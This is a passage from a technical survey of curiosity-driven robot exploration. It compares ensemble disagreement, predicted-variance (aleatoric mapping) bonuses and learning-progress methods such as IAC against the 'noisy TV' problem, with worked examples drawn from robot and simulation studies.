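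Sticky actions only roughly imitate a robot's motors. A real arm usually carries out the right command with a small error, and seldom carries out a completely different one. The game experiments also measured uncertainty with dropout, in which a single network makes several predictions with different parts switched off at random. This did worse than using five separate models.

### The experiment on a Sawyer arm

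For the real-world test, the researchers placed a Sawyer, a research arm with seven joints, in front of a table. A fixed Kinect v2 camera recorded colour and depth. Each run started with three objects on the table, few enough that random movements would usually miss them. A person put objects back after 100 interactions, or sooner if none were left in front of the robot.

Each action was a complete push or grasp. The policy chose one of 224 × 224 points on the table, one of 16 directions, and whether to push with the gripper closed or try to grasp, which gave about 1.6 million possible actions. The policy network gave each point a probability and processed 16 rotated copies of the image, one for each direction. Because every copy went through the same network, it did not have to learn each direction from scratch.

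The robot received no reward for touching objects. The researchers counted contacts from changes in the camera image, but only to measure progress. They trained one policy on disagreement, by differentiating through the models, and another on prediction error, using REINFORCE.

The researchers then tested the policies saved after 700 interactions on objects from a set of ten that were not among the 20 used in training. Each policy made 80 attempts with three objects on the table, and the researchers reset the scene after every ten attempts.

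| Policy | Attempts that touched an object |
|---|---|
| Disagreement, trained through the models | 67% |
| Random actions | 17% |
| Prediction error, trained with REINFORCE | 1% |

That is about 54 contacts in 80 attempts for disagreement, 14 for random actions and one for prediction error. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference between 67% and 17% would be about 7 percentage points, so chance variation between attempts is unlikely to explain that gap. But the researchers tested only one saved policy per method, so the figures don't show how much the result would vary if the robot trained again.

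### What caused the gap?

The two trained policies differed in their bonus and in their training algorithm, and the second difference may matter more. In a simulated version of the task with one object, Pathak and colleagues used the same disagreement bonus with both algorithms, and training through the models was about ten times faster than REINFORCE. A policy that needs thousands of attempts to learn will show little benefit after 700, whatever its bonus.

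The 1% result also looks more like failed training than a noisy-TV trap. The camera was fixed, so the robot could not turn it towards a noisier view. The objects were probably the least predictable things the arm could affect, since pushes and grasps have varied results. A robot that had learned to pursue prediction error should therefore have touched them more often than a random one did. This robot almost always missed them, and the researchers describe its policy as having collapsed.

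Counting contacts would not reveal a trap, because a robot stuck on a bunch of keys would score 100%. To detect this, the researchers would have had to record which objects the robot touched and whether its predictions for them improved.

They also added no noise source, such as a screen on the table, and rewarded each action only for the disagreement it immediately produced. A noisy TV is most harmful when an agent learns to go to it and stay there, which takes more than one step. The experiment is good evidence that a real arm can learn to find objects from a few hundred attempts with no task reward, but it provides much less evidence about whether disagreement protects a real robot from noise.

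Two changes would make the comparison more informative. Training disagreement with REINFORCE on the same arm would show how much the algorithm contributed. Repeating the runs with a planted noise source switched on and off would show how much noise degrades each bonus.

### Errors that all the models share

Disagreement can be low when every model is wrong in the same way. Suppose five models predict 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, and the true value is always 0.9. The disagreement is 0.00004, but the squared error is about 0.16. In Mavor-Parker and colleagues' terms, disagreement measures the variance part of the error but not the bias.

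This is likely on a robot because the five models usually have the same design and receive the same features. If the features from a pretrained image network contain little information about a transparent cup, none of the models can predict where the cup will go, and all of them may settle on the same average. The robot then loses interest in something it could have learned about with better features. The same happens with a lamp on a timer when the robot has no clock, but in that case the loss of interest is welcome.

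Resampling the data doesn't help with shared errors, since every sample lacks the same information. The engineer can look for them by recording prediction error alongside disagreement. If disagreement is low and the error stays high, the cause is either noise or a shared error. To help tell which, the engineer can add a sensor, a longer history or different features and check whether the error falls.

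### Contacts on which the models keep disagreeing

The opposite problem occurs when the models never converge on the same prediction. Pathak and colleagues expected disagreement to fade for things that are merely difficult to predict, such as the bunch of keys, because every model would learn to predict the average outcome. This requires the models to have enough data and to average over the details they cannot predict. A large network trained on a few hundred pushes may instead memorise individual outcomes, and five networks that have memorised different samples will keep disagreeing.

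Contacts make this more likely because a small change in an action can change its result completely. A block pushed towards the edge of a table either stays on or falls off, and the models differ slightly on the push length at which it falls. If staying counts as 0 and falling as 1, and three models predict a fall while two do not, the disagreement is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, the largest value possible with five such predictions. More data narrows the range of pushes over which the models disagree, but the disagreement inside that range can stay as large as before. A policy that follows the derivative of disagreement could keep pushing blocks to the edge.

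White noise on a screen can cause a related problem, even though the outcome has a simple average. Each frame is new to the models, and their predictions may differ until they have learned that the pattern in the current frame doesn't affect the next one. The digit experiment avoided most of this problem because its starting images were always recognisable as 0s or 1s.

### Plan2Explore: seeking disagreement in advance

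The Sawyer policy looked only one action ahead. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) extended disagreement to long sequences of actions. Like ALAN, their method, Plan2Explore, uses a world model that makes its predictions in a compressed code of the image.

Five small networks each predict the features of the next image from the current code and action. The variance of their predictions is the bonus. A policy trains on sequences imagined by the world model and learns to favour those that lead to high disagreement. The robot or simulated body then carries out the policy, adds the new data to its store, and retrains all the models. The five networks add little computing time because they share one large world model.

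Training the policy in imagination lets the agent head for places predicted to be new. An ordinary curiosity method calculates the bonus after the agent has arrived, and by the time the policy has learned to return, the place may no longer be new. Sekar and colleagues tested the benefit by comparing Plan2Explore with a version that could plan only one step beyond its stored experience, and the full method performed better.

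Their experiments used 20 tasks with simulated bodies, seen through images of 64 by 64 pixels. After exploring without rewards, Plan2Explore learned the tasks inside its world model and performed nearly as well as Dreamer, a method that had received the task rewards throughout. When the researchers trained Dreamer only to run forward in the cheetah body, it failed at running backward and flipping, while Plan2Explore's world model supported all of these tasks.

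In the tests of fast adaptation, exploration took 1,000 episodes, or a million steps. A robot taking ten steps a second would have to move continuously for about 28 hours to complete them. Sekar and colleagues argued that disagreement would also fade in random environments, but these experiments compared performance on control tasks and did not include a noisy TV.

They justify the bonus as an approximation of expected information gain, the amount the next observation should reveal about which model is right:

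information gain = total uncertainty about the next observation − uncertainty that would remain if the right model were known

The second term is the noise. For a normally distributed reading with noise variance σ² and disagreement σ²/n, the information gain is

½ ln((σ² + σ²/n) / σ²) = ½ ln(1 + 1/n)

The noise variance cancels, so after ten samples the flickering patch and a quiet view both have an information gain of 0.048, even though their disagreement differs by a factor of 100. Plan2Explore's networks use the same noise variance everywhere, so the bonus does not include this correction. The next section describes models that predict the σ² it requires.

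### Successors in simulation

Disagreement remained a common exploration bonus in 2025 and 2026. *InDRiVE* (2025) added it to DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, and used it to explore the driving simulator CARLA before learning specific driving tasks. A December 2025 paper with the same short title compared disagreement with prediction error in inverse-dynamics features and with random network distillation. All three bonuses used the same features, stored data and training budget, a control that the Sawyer comparison lacked.

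*SENSEI* (2025) combined disagreement with a reward for situations that a foundation model, a large pretrained model, rates as interesting. Disagreement alone does not distinguish learning how a drawer opens from learning how the arm looks in an unusual pose. The added reward can direct the robot towards the drawer, but it does not filter out noise, and the foundation model might well rate a television as interesting.

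Disagreement had good but mixed results in the broadest comparison so far. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested 24 bonuses in the same DreamerV3 framework. Disagreement was among the best on 25 simulated movement tasks in which the agent received joint readings and similar measurements. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting that the agent saw as images, a simple prediction-error bonus did very well. The researchers ranked the bonuses by how useful the resulting world models were for later tasks, so the results don't measure resistance to a noisy TV. However, they suggest that an engineer whose robot has little uneven noise may gain nothing from training five models instead of one.

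Some recent papers use "disagreement" for a different quantity. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost et al., 2026) trains a single model to generate several possible futures for the same action, and measures the variance among those futures. For a well-trained model, this is the variance of the outcome. In the earlier example, it would stay at 0.04 after any number of samples, just as prediction error does. The paper uses this variance to help a planner search for goals hidden from view, where several possible futures are a reason to go and look, but as a curiosity bonus it would attract a robot to a television.

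### Successors on physical robots

Two of the later systems ran on real hardware. The first was ALAN (2023), whose Franka arm used disagreement over predicted changes outside its own body. LEXA, the comparison method in that study, did poorly with plain disagreement. Its exploration policy uses the bonus from Plan2Explore, according to *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023). Mendonca and colleagues attributed the poor results to how much of the image the arm took up. If they are right, the models had too few samples to agree on the robot's own appearance, and the arm would have to be masked out before disagreement could direct the robot to objects.

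The second system, from *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (Zheng, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025), was a silicone arm that bends when the air pressure in its six chambers changes. Instead of camera images, its forward models used 32 numbers, made up of the chamber pressures and motion-capture data from markers at the middle and tip of the arm. The robot chose new pressures once a second because air and silicone respond slowly.

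Their method, SoftAE, rewards disagreement but plans more optimistically than Plan2Explore. At each imagined step, the models give an average prediction μ and a disagreement σ, expressed here as a standard deviation. The planner can choose any outcome for the arm between μ − βσ and μ + βσ, and it chooses the one that leads to the most disagreement later on. If the models predict that the tip will move 100 mm with σ = 5 mm, and β is 2, the planner can choose any movement from 90 to 110 mm. This encourages the robot to attempt positions that it may not be able to reach.

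The researchers compared SoftAE with random actions and with H-UCRL, a method that learned only to reach one nearby target. All three used the same kind of forward models and planner, so the comparison isolates the effect of data collection much better than the Sawyer experiment did. The researchers trained each method three times. All three performed about equally well on the nearby target, but SoftAE did best on a target near the limit of the arm's reach.

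On 20 random targets, SoftAE missed by 2 mm on average and by 4.70 mm at worst, while H-UCRL's largest miss was 49.41 mm. Random exploration did reasonably well near the resting position but was less consistent overall. In a simulated soft arm, Zheng and colleagues found that random actions tended to cancel out, so the arm rarely bent far. Even with five times as much data, random exploration still did worse on a distant target.

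These results show that disagreement can guide a physical robot with imperfect motors and a body that is hard to model. They don't show an advantage over prediction error, which was not among the methods compared, and the robot had no noisy TV to avoid. Using motion capture also avoided the flicker, shadows and image grain that a camera would have added. Zheng and colleagues leave vision and touch to future work and suggest computing disagreement in learned features, as Plan2Explore does.

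## Separating noise from ignorance in the model's predictions

Ensemble disagreement fades as data accumulates, but a robot limited to a few hundred interactions may use most of them exploring noise before that happens. A forward model can also learn how noisy each situation is by predicting a variance along with the next sensor reading. The robot can then subtract the expected noise from its bonus or compare it with the ensemble's disagreement.

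### Training a model to predict its own errors

For each sensor reading y, such a model outputs a mean μ̂ and a variance v. Nobody has to supply the correct variance, because training compares v with the model's own errors. The loss for one reading is

L = (y − μ̂)² / v + ln v

Apart from constants, this is the negative log-probability of the reading under a normal distribution with that mean and variance. A larger v shrinks the first term but increases the second, so predicting a huge variance everywhere does not minimise the loss. The average loss is lowest when v equals the average squared error. For example, if the squared error averages 0.04, the average loss is −0.61 for v = 0.01, −2.22 for v = 0.04 and −1.58 for v = 0.16.

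The predicted variance v depends on the observation and the action, so the model can learn a large v for a flickering screen and a small one for the wall beside it. But v approaches the whole expected squared error, (μ − μ̂)² + σ², which includes any error that more training would remove, so a single model gives no direct measure of ignorance. Researchers often train several variance-predicting models instead, called a probabilistic ensemble.

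### The law of total variance

Suppose each of k models predicts a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and variance vᵢ. If a program picks one of the models at random and draws a reading from its distribution, the readings have a total variance of

Var(y) = (1/k) Σᵢ vᵢ + (1/k) Σᵢ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the means. This is the law of total variance. It holds because the average of y² under model i is vᵢ + μᵢ². Averaging that over the models and subtracting μ̄² gives the two terms. The average predicted variance estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty, and is the same quantity as the ensemble disagreement of the previous section.

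Take three models that predict what will happen if the robot turns to a flickering screen or pulls an unfamiliar drawer:

| | Screen | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | 0.5, 1.2, 1.9 |
| Predicted standard deviation (all three models) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average predicted variance (aleatoric) | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Variance of the means (epistemic) | 0.027 | 0.327 |
| Total variance | 0.517 | 0.337 |

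A robot rewarded for total variance would choose the screen, but rewarding it only for epistemic variance would make it choose the drawer, where its bonus would be 12 times as large as at the screen.

With a predicted variance, the robot can also estimate the information gain that Plan2Explore only approximates. The estimate is ½ ln(total variance/aleatoric variance), which gives 0.026 for the screen and 1.76 for the drawer. The formula assumes that the combined prediction is normal, but the drawer's has three narrow peaks and is far from normal, so 1.76 is too high. Pulling the drawer can at most reveal which of the three models is right, a gain of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, which is still about 40 times the gain for the screen.

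### Aleatoric mapping agents

A single variance-predicting model can still provide a useful bonus if the robot also waits to see the outcome. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, built agents that subtract the predicted variance from the squared error. They call them aleatoric mapping agents, and the bonus is

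r = Σⱼ (yⱼ − μ̂ⱼ)² − η Σⱼ vⱼ

where j runs over the pixels and η sets how much variance to subtract. For the flickering patch from the first section, with a noise variance of 0.04, the average bonus is 0.04 − 0.04 = 0 once the model has learned both the mean and the variance. In a new place the model has learned neither, so the error can exceed the predicted variance and the agent gets a bonus.

Unlike inverse-dynamics features, this method works whether or not the robot causes the noise. The model receives the action as an input, so it can learn that pressing the button on the remote control leads to a large variance.

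### Tests with televisions in simulation

Mavor-Parker and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation. They began with the handwritten digits Pathak and colleagues used in 2019, where a 1 is followed by a random digit. The model learned to predict high variance for most of the image after a 1, and the bonus for a 1 became equal to the bonus for a 0.

The next test was a grid world of four or six rooms, where the agent saw only its surroundings. An otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. An agent rewarded for plain prediction error visited far fewer places when this action was available, while the aleatoric mapping agent was almost unaffected. Disagreement among several forward models also worked well. Random network distillation did not, although researchers had usually assumed it was robust to noise.

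In the harder video games Mario and Space Invaders, an extra action turned on a television, which replaced the game's picture with a random photograph repeated to fill the screen. The agents received no reward except their bonus. With this television, the aleatoric mapping agent did better than agents using pixel prediction error, inverse-dynamics features, random network distillation or ensemble disagreement. In Mario, the researchers also tried a television that showed random pixels. Ensemble disagreement did considerably worse with random pixels than with photographs, and only the aleatoric mapping agent avoided a severe drop in performance.

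Disagreement failed here, although it had beaten prediction error in front of a television in Pathak and colleagues' maze. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that disagreement and random network distillation fail when the trap contains many new images. Every frame of random pixels is new to the models, so they never get the repeated samples that would reduce their disagreement.

Without a television, the aleatoric mapping agent did only about as well as pixel prediction error, and both did worse than inverse-dynamics features and random network distillation. In the games, the researchers tuned the aleatoric mapping agent's settings but ran the competing methods with their defaults, which may have widened the gap between them.

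The Atari game Bank Heist contains a natural trap. A car robs banks in a maze, and the banks move to random places each time the car leaves the maze and returns. An agent driven by prediction error in inverse-dynamics features kept going in and out while dropping dynamite. When the agent also predicted a variance for those features, it stopped doing this and covered more of the maze. In the 2021 version of the paper, Mavor-Parker and colleagues report that the trapped agent earned a high game score because new banks sometimes appeared right under the car. An engineer who judged exploration by task score would therefore have missed the trap.

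### How much variance to subtract

The method has a second setting, λ, which multiplies the ln v term in the loss. It changes what the model learns. For a reading with noise variance σ², the loss is now smallest at v = σ²/λ, so the average bonus that remains for pure noise is

σ² − η · σ²/λ = σ² (1 − η/λ)

With η = λ = 1, nothing remains. If η is larger than λ, the agent loses reward for visiting noisy situations. Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried several combinations, and the formula gives the share of the noise that each should leave in the bonus:

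| Test | η | λ | Noise left in the bonus, in theory | Result without TV | Result with TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms (new places) | 0.5 | 0.1 | −4σ² | 100 | 70 |
| Rooms | 1 | 0.1 | −9σ² | 100 | 92 |
| Rooms | 2 | 0.1 | −19σ² | 115 | 107 |
| Rooms | 1 | 1 | 0 | 85 | 5 |
| Rooms | 1 | 10 | 0.9σ² | 44 | 3 |
| Mario (distance) | 2 | 0.1 | −19σ² | 598 | 641 |
| Mario | 2 | 1 | −σ² | 616 | 715 |
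| Mario | 1 | 1 | 0 | 725 | 814 |
| Mario | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5σ² | 568 | 516 |
| Mario | 2 | 10 | 0.8σ² | 1,092 | 451 |

The results in Mario match the formula fairly well. The setting that removed the least noise did best without the television and worst with it. In the rooms, however, the agent with η = λ = 1 was trapped, although in theory its bonus for noise was zero. Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain that observations in the rooms contain few active features, which makes the model less likely to predict a large variance. The only settings that worked there were ones that would heavily penalise a noise source if its variance were estimated correctly.

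Another reason may be that the researchers set negative bonuses to zero in the rooms. Even when the variance v is correct, the squared error of a noisy reading is sometimes above v and sometimes below it. Setting the negative values to zero therefore leaves an average bonus of 0.48σ² for a single normally distributed reading. Summing over many readings before this step reduces the remaining bonus but does not eliminate it.

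A noise penalty could hinder a robot that is supposed to learn about objects, because pushing and grasping have a higher noise floor than moving through empty air. The robot may avoid contact before it has learned the parts of it that are predictable.

The robot also needs data to estimate the variance. With n normally distributed readings of one situation, the estimate has a relative standard error of about √(2/n). After 30 looks at the patch, v is uncertain by about 0.01, which is as large as the nearly mastered object's bonus in the first section. Reducing that uncertainty to 0.001 would take about 3,200 looks. Disagreement would be only 0.0013 after the same 30 looks, so subtracting a variance is most useful when the noise looks new each time but its strength is easy to recognise, as with random pixels on a screen.

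### Separate weights for ignorance and noise

Robot planners used probabilistic ensembles before aleatoric mapping agents existed. PETS, a planner from 2018, tests many action sequences in an ensemble of models. It predicts several possible futures for each sequence, switching at random between the models, and picks the sequence with the highest average reward. Noise and ignorance both spread out the predicted futures, and PETS does not distinguish between them.

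Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, added that distinction. Their planner minimises

cost = task cost + w_A · (aleatoric standard deviation) − w_E · (epistemic standard deviation)

summed over the predicted steps. It is attracted to what the models do not know and avoids what they have learned is random. The aleatoric part is the average predicted variance along the sampled futures. For the epistemic part, the planner follows the average prediction instead, so that sampled noise does not inflate it, and measures how much the models differ in both their means and their variances.

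Their clearest test was a simulated platform game with three bridges over lava. One bridge was long and had walls, one was shorter and had none, and the shortest had strong random winds. PETS found the bridge without walls and stopped exploring. With a small epistemic bonus, the agent explored much more of the game, including the other routes. The researchers then had both planners use the model trained on the data from this exploration to reach the goal. PETS tried the windy bridge and succeeded in 58% of attempts, while the new planner avoided the noise and succeeded in up to 96%. When the penalty for noise was too large, the agent hardly moved.

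This is direct evidence that separating the uncertainties can guide exploration, but it comes from a simple simulation. Vlastelica and colleagues also simulated a robot arm carrying a box and a four-legged robot leaning over an obstacle. In those two tests, the planner used copies of the noisy simulator instead of learned models, so the tests show what a planner can do with correct noise estimates, but not whether a robot can learn those estimates. The researchers left real systems to future work.

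### A walking robot that avoids what it doesn't know

The uncertainty estimates did reach hardware in Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, but for the opposite purpose. Their system trained a walking policy for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, entirely inside a learned model. A policy trained this way can discover movements that work only because the model is wrong. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted the epistemic variance from the reward:

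reward = task reward − λ · (variance of the five predicted means)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and a value of 1 worked best. At 0.5 or below, policies that did well in the model made the robot fall or collide when tested outside it. At 2 or above, the robot often stood still.

The data for the real robot came from about an hour of walking, or 180,000 steps. An existing controller followed randomly chosen speeds inside a rectangular area, so the model's uncertainty did not affect where the robot went. A curiosity bonus would add the same variance to the reward. The experiment gives some reason to trust that variance, because it rose with the actual prediction error as the model predicted further ahead.

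The study gives much less evidence about noise. The model received 45 numbers, such as speeds, joint angles and forces, but no camera images. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty stayed low throughout, so the ensemble had little noise to separate from ignorance.

Li and colleagues showed a video of the real robot walking. They presented a later version of the work at ICLR 2026 as *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*. According to ETH Zurich's project page, its policies perform about as well on hardware as strong methods that learn through live interaction. Outside researchers cannot easily repeat this result. For *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) had to rebuild the system because the published code lacked both the part that learns from stored data and the data itself.

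Zymla and colleagues used epistemic variance to decide how far ahead their model predicts during training. It predicts up to 32 steps ahead but stops as soon as its five prediction heads differ too much. On simulated ANYmal D data, this reduced the number of predicted steps from 3,250 to 924 and made predictions over 160 steps somewhat more accurate. Stopping early saves computing time but does not affect which data the robot collects.

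### Rewarding information about friction and mass

*Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reports exploration on real robots with a bonus that accounts for noise. The method rewards movements that reveal physical properties of the robot and its surroundings, such as friction or mass, and does not split a variance into two parts.

The bonus is based on Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probability of the observed movement depends on each property. If changing a property φ shifts the expected reading μ, and the noise has a constant standard deviation σ, a single reading carries the information

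F = (∂μ/∂φ)² / σ²

Suppose a block slides 10 mm less when the friction coefficient rises by 0.1, and the sliding distance has a random spread of 2 mm. Then F = (100/2)² = 2,500, and one push can determine the friction coefficient to within a standard deviation of 1/√2,500 = 0.02 at best. If the spread is 4 mm, F falls to 625 and the smallest possible standard deviation rises to 0.04. Noise therefore reduces this bonus, whereas it increases one based on prediction error. Watching a television adds no bonus because the picture does not depend on friction.

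A robot can often infer only combinations of properties from its real movements. On ice, for example, it may be unable to tell a slippery floor from a weak motor. The method selects properties that can be identified from the data and reduces the influence of the rest on the bonus. In navigation and manipulation tasks, some on real robots, Yu and colleagues report improvements of 35.23% from selecting identifiable properties and 21.98% from reducing the influence of the others.

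Of the hardware studies here, this one comes closest to a curious robot that accounts for noise. But someone has to list the physical properties in advance and provide a model that uses them, so a robot rewarded for learning about friction and mass gets no bonus for discovering that a drawer opens.

*Breaking the Epistemic Trap* (Banerjee and Goan, 2026), published the same month, uses a noise floor to detect faults. Banerjee and Goan trained five networks on 300 steps of normal walking by a simulated two-legged robot, then stopped training them. The system then measures how many standard deviations the current error is above the average error from normal walking. If normal errors average 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.01, an error of 0.07 is three standard deviations above the average. The researchers want a robot to respond to such signals with movements that help it find the fault,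 but their evidence comes from simulation. The fixed noise floor would also be a poor basis for a curiosity bonus, because it is the same everywhere, so every unusually noisy view would exceed it.

### Noise depends on what the model can see

The split between noise and ignorance depends partly on the model. The flicker of a mains lamp, for example, is largely random to a model with one input frame but predictable to a model with three. An ensemble of one-frame models would learn to predict the flicker as variance, and all its members would agree on that variance.

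When Ma and Rodriguez pushed blocks on polyurethane in 2018, the starting orientation explained most of the variation in the result. A forward model without it would also count that variation as noise. Banerjee and Goan's fault detector had the same problem. It could not detect that the motors were responding one step late until the researchers added an estimate of acceleration, which takes three successive observations to compute.

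This is mostly the right behaviour for choosing where to explore. A robot whose model receives one frame cannot learn to predict the lamp however long it watches, so it should move on. But the robot may also lose interest in something it could have learned with a better input. The engineer can use the predicted variance to find such cases and choose which pushes or views to test again with a longer history or another sensor.

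### When the variance covers what the robot could learn

A more serious problem arises when the predicted variance v grows faster than the predicted mean improves. Suppose the model's squared error on an unfamiliar object is 0.25 and would fall to 0.01 with practice. If v adapts first, it rises toward 0.25, and the aleatoric mapping bonus falls toward zero before the model has learned anything about the object.

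The loss makes this worse because it divides each squared error by v, so corrections to the mean are proportional to 1/v. With v = 0.25, these corrections are 25 times weaker than with v = 0.01. The model can then settle on a poor prediction with a large variance, and the robot gets no reward for collecting the data that would improve the prediction.

One of Mavor-Parker and colleagues' runs may be an example. In Bank Heist, four of their five agents that predicted pixels explored the maze well or very well, but the fifth stopped exploring. Exploration also declined late in Mario, but it declined with other curiosity methods too, so the predicted variance was probably not the cause there.

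The engineer can prevent this by training the mean on ordinary squared error and fitting the variance separately, which removes the weaker corrections. Another option is to limit v to the noise floor measured on the robot. With a limit of 0.04, the unfamiliar object would keep a bonus of at least 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. A third option is to use ensemble disagreement, which does not subtract v, so a large predicted variance cannot cancel it directly. But if all the models settle on the same poor mean, their disagreement also vanishes.

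### Can a robot estimate the two parts separately?

The law of total variance is exact, but its terms describe the predictions of a set of models. They equal the true noise and the true ignorance only if the models are good. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to subtract only the noise. They add that variance estimates can be unreliable for data unlike the training data, and a curious robot seeks out such data. Yu and colleagues write that the two kinds of uncertainty are distinct in theory but often overlap in practice.

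Large networks trained on little data can memorise the noise, as with the pushes in the previous section, and then disagree in their predictions, which makes the noise look like ignorance. Their errors on the training data are close to zero, so they also learn a tiny variance. A network that is too small to fit a complicated but regular movement has the opposite problem, and predicts a high variance as if the movement were noise.

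The number also depends on how the robot calculates it. Zymla and colleagues compared five prediction heads with a single network that used dropout at three different rates. They recorded the epistemic variance two steps ahead, at the end of the first phase of training on the same simulated robot data:

| Estimator | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|
| Five prediction heads | 0.081 |
| Dropout, 10% switched off | 0.083 |
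| Dropout, 40% switched off | 0.179 |
| Dropout, 80% switched off | 0.385 |

The amount of data was the same in every row, so ignorance about the robot is unlikely to explain a more than fourfold difference between the dropout rates. An engineer cannot reuse a threshold or bonus weight from one estimator with another.

A curiosity bonus does not need exact values, though, because it only has to rank situations correctly. In the example of the screen and the drawer, the ranking would stay the same even if either epistemic variance were wrong by a factor of ten. The ranking would be wrong if the models failed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in the noisiest places, where a robot most needs the distinction.

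An engineer can check the predicted variance v on a physical robot by repeating one command from the same starting pose, as in the noise measurements described earlier, and comparing the variance of the readings with v. If the gripper's position has a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, v should be close to 0.25 mm². A much larger value means that the model is treating something learnable as noise, and a much smaller value means that it has memorised its data. The engineer should run the check on both a noisy view and a quiet one, because a model that predicts the same average variance for both can be accurate overall and still lead the robot to seek out the noisy view.

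## Rewarding improvement in prediction instead of error

Subtracting a predicted variance works only if the model estimates the noise correctly. A robot can avoid that estimate by comparing its current prediction error with its own earlier error in the same kind of situation. The bonus is then learning progress, the fall in prediction error over recent experience:

learning progress = (average of older squared errors) − (average of recent squared errors)

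Both averages contain the noise floor σ². If the noise is the same in both periods, it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, leaving only the reduction in error due to learning. The flickering patch from the first section has an average error of 0.04 in both periods, so its bonus averages zero, as does the bonus for a mastered object with an error of 0.01 in both. An object whose error falls from 0.25 to 0.20 gives a bonus of 0.05. The noise cancels equally well whether it comes from a lamp in the background or the robot's own slipping gripper.

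The total reward is also limited. As the object's prediction error falls from 0.25 to 0.01, the rewards for improvement add up to 0.24, and after that the robot receives no more reward from the object.

### Choosing the right comparison

In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement: the robot measures its error in a situation, trains on the outcome, and measures the error for the same situation again. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) object that this fails for models that learn from a single example and that chance fluctuations can distort it. If a model memorises each outcome, its error after training is always zero, so the "improvement" equals the whole prediction error and static is as attractive as it was when the robot was rewarded for error. If a model moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each reading,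 its error always shrinks by a tenth, so noisy readings earn the largest rewards because they have the largest errors. The robot should therefore measure both errors on outcomes it has not yet trained on.

Other early systems compared the current error with the error of the last few moments, whatever the robot had been doing. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) describes a robot in front of a television showing static. When the robot closes its eyes, the picture turns black and perfectly predictable, so its prediction error drops. The robot has learned nothing, but the drop looks like progress, so it keeps opening and closing its eyes. If the error is 0.04 with open eyes and zero with closed ones, and the reward ignores increases in error, the robot gets a reward of 0.04 each time it closes its eyes. Subtracting the increases would cancel the gain over a full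 cycle, but every switch between a hard activity and an easy one would still distort the reward.

Their remedy is to compare each prediction error only with earlier errors in similar situations. When the robot closes its eyes, it compares its error with the error from the last time they were closed, so the measured progress is zero. The difficulty is that the robot has to work out for itself which situations are similar.

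### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity on the AIBO

Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC), the method of Oudeyer and colleagues, divides the robot's memories into regions as it explores. Each memory is a list of numbers that records the sensor readings, the action and the outcome. All memories start in one region. When a region holds more than a set number of memories, 50 in the 2004 experiment, the program splits it in two along one of these numbers, such as the angle of the head. It chooses the split that minimises the sum of the outcome variances on the two sides, each weighted by the number of memories on that side, so that the outcomes within each side are as similar as possible.

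Suppose that, of 50 memories, the robot saw a toy in exactly the 20 where its head was turned beyond a certain angle. With 1 for "toy" and 0 for "no toy", the variance over all 50 is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A cut at that angle reduces the variance to zero on both sides, so the program cuts there.

Each region has its own forward model and its own list of past errors. When a region splits, the new regions inherit its list. The model is a nearest-neighbour predictor, which finds the most similar memory and copies its outcome. For pure noise with variance σ², the copied outcome and the new one are both random, so the expected squared error is 2σ² instead of the σ² from predicting the mean. But the error stays at that level, so the progress is still zero.

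To choose an action, the robot generates candidates, looks up which region each belongs to, and takes the one whose region has recently shown the most progress. About 20% of the time, it acts at random instead.

In 2004, Oudeyer and colleagues ran IAC on a Sony AIBO robot dog placed on a baby's play mat. One toy was suitable for biting and another for hitting. Five numbers controlled the robot's actions: two for the direction of its head, two for the strength and angle of a blow with its leg, and one for how deeply it crouched to bite. Three binary sensors detected whether a tagged toy was in view, whether something was in the mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of the head. Each action took about a second.

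The researchers describe a typical run in five phases:

1. The robot moved at random, because it had few regions to compare.
2. It mostly looked around and learned that many directions contained no toy.
3. It bit and hit a lot, but seldom towards the toys.
4. It turned to the toys more often, without matching the action to the toy.
5. It bit the toy suited to biting and hit the one suited to hitting. At times it did so 30 times as often as a robot acting at random.

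Other runs had a similar structure, though the number and order of phases varied. This is early evidence that learning progress can lead a physical robot from easy activities to harder ones without a task reward.

The AIBO experiment is much weaker evidence about noise. The researchers planted no noise source and did not run a robot rewarded for prediction error for comparison, although they did not control the room, and people walking past could trigger the swing sensor. A television would hardly have affected this AIBO, because its vision system detected only whether a tag was present. The researchers cite an earlier experiment with a simulated robot to support the claim that IAC escapes noise.

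The 2007 paper gives an example closer to ordinary robot noise. A robot that seeks prediction error might discover that running fast into a wall makes it bounce unpredictably, and keep running into the wall. The bounce is too hard to predict in practice, like the movements of the bunch of keys. If the error never falls, IAC's bonus for the collision averages zero.

### A more robust version and its tests

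IAC depends heavily on good cuts. If it divides a region where everything is equally learnable, it tends to explore only the half that happens to show more progress. It also keeps cutting, so it concentrates on smaller and smaller regions. Baranes and Oudeyer (2009), in *R-IAC*, made four changes:

- The robot picks regions at random, with probabilities that rise with their progress, instead of always taking the best one.
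- It keeps the large regions after cutting them and measures progress at every size.
- It cuts where the difference in progress between the two sides is largest.
- In 10% of its choices, it first picks a region by progress and then the action with the largest expected error inside it.
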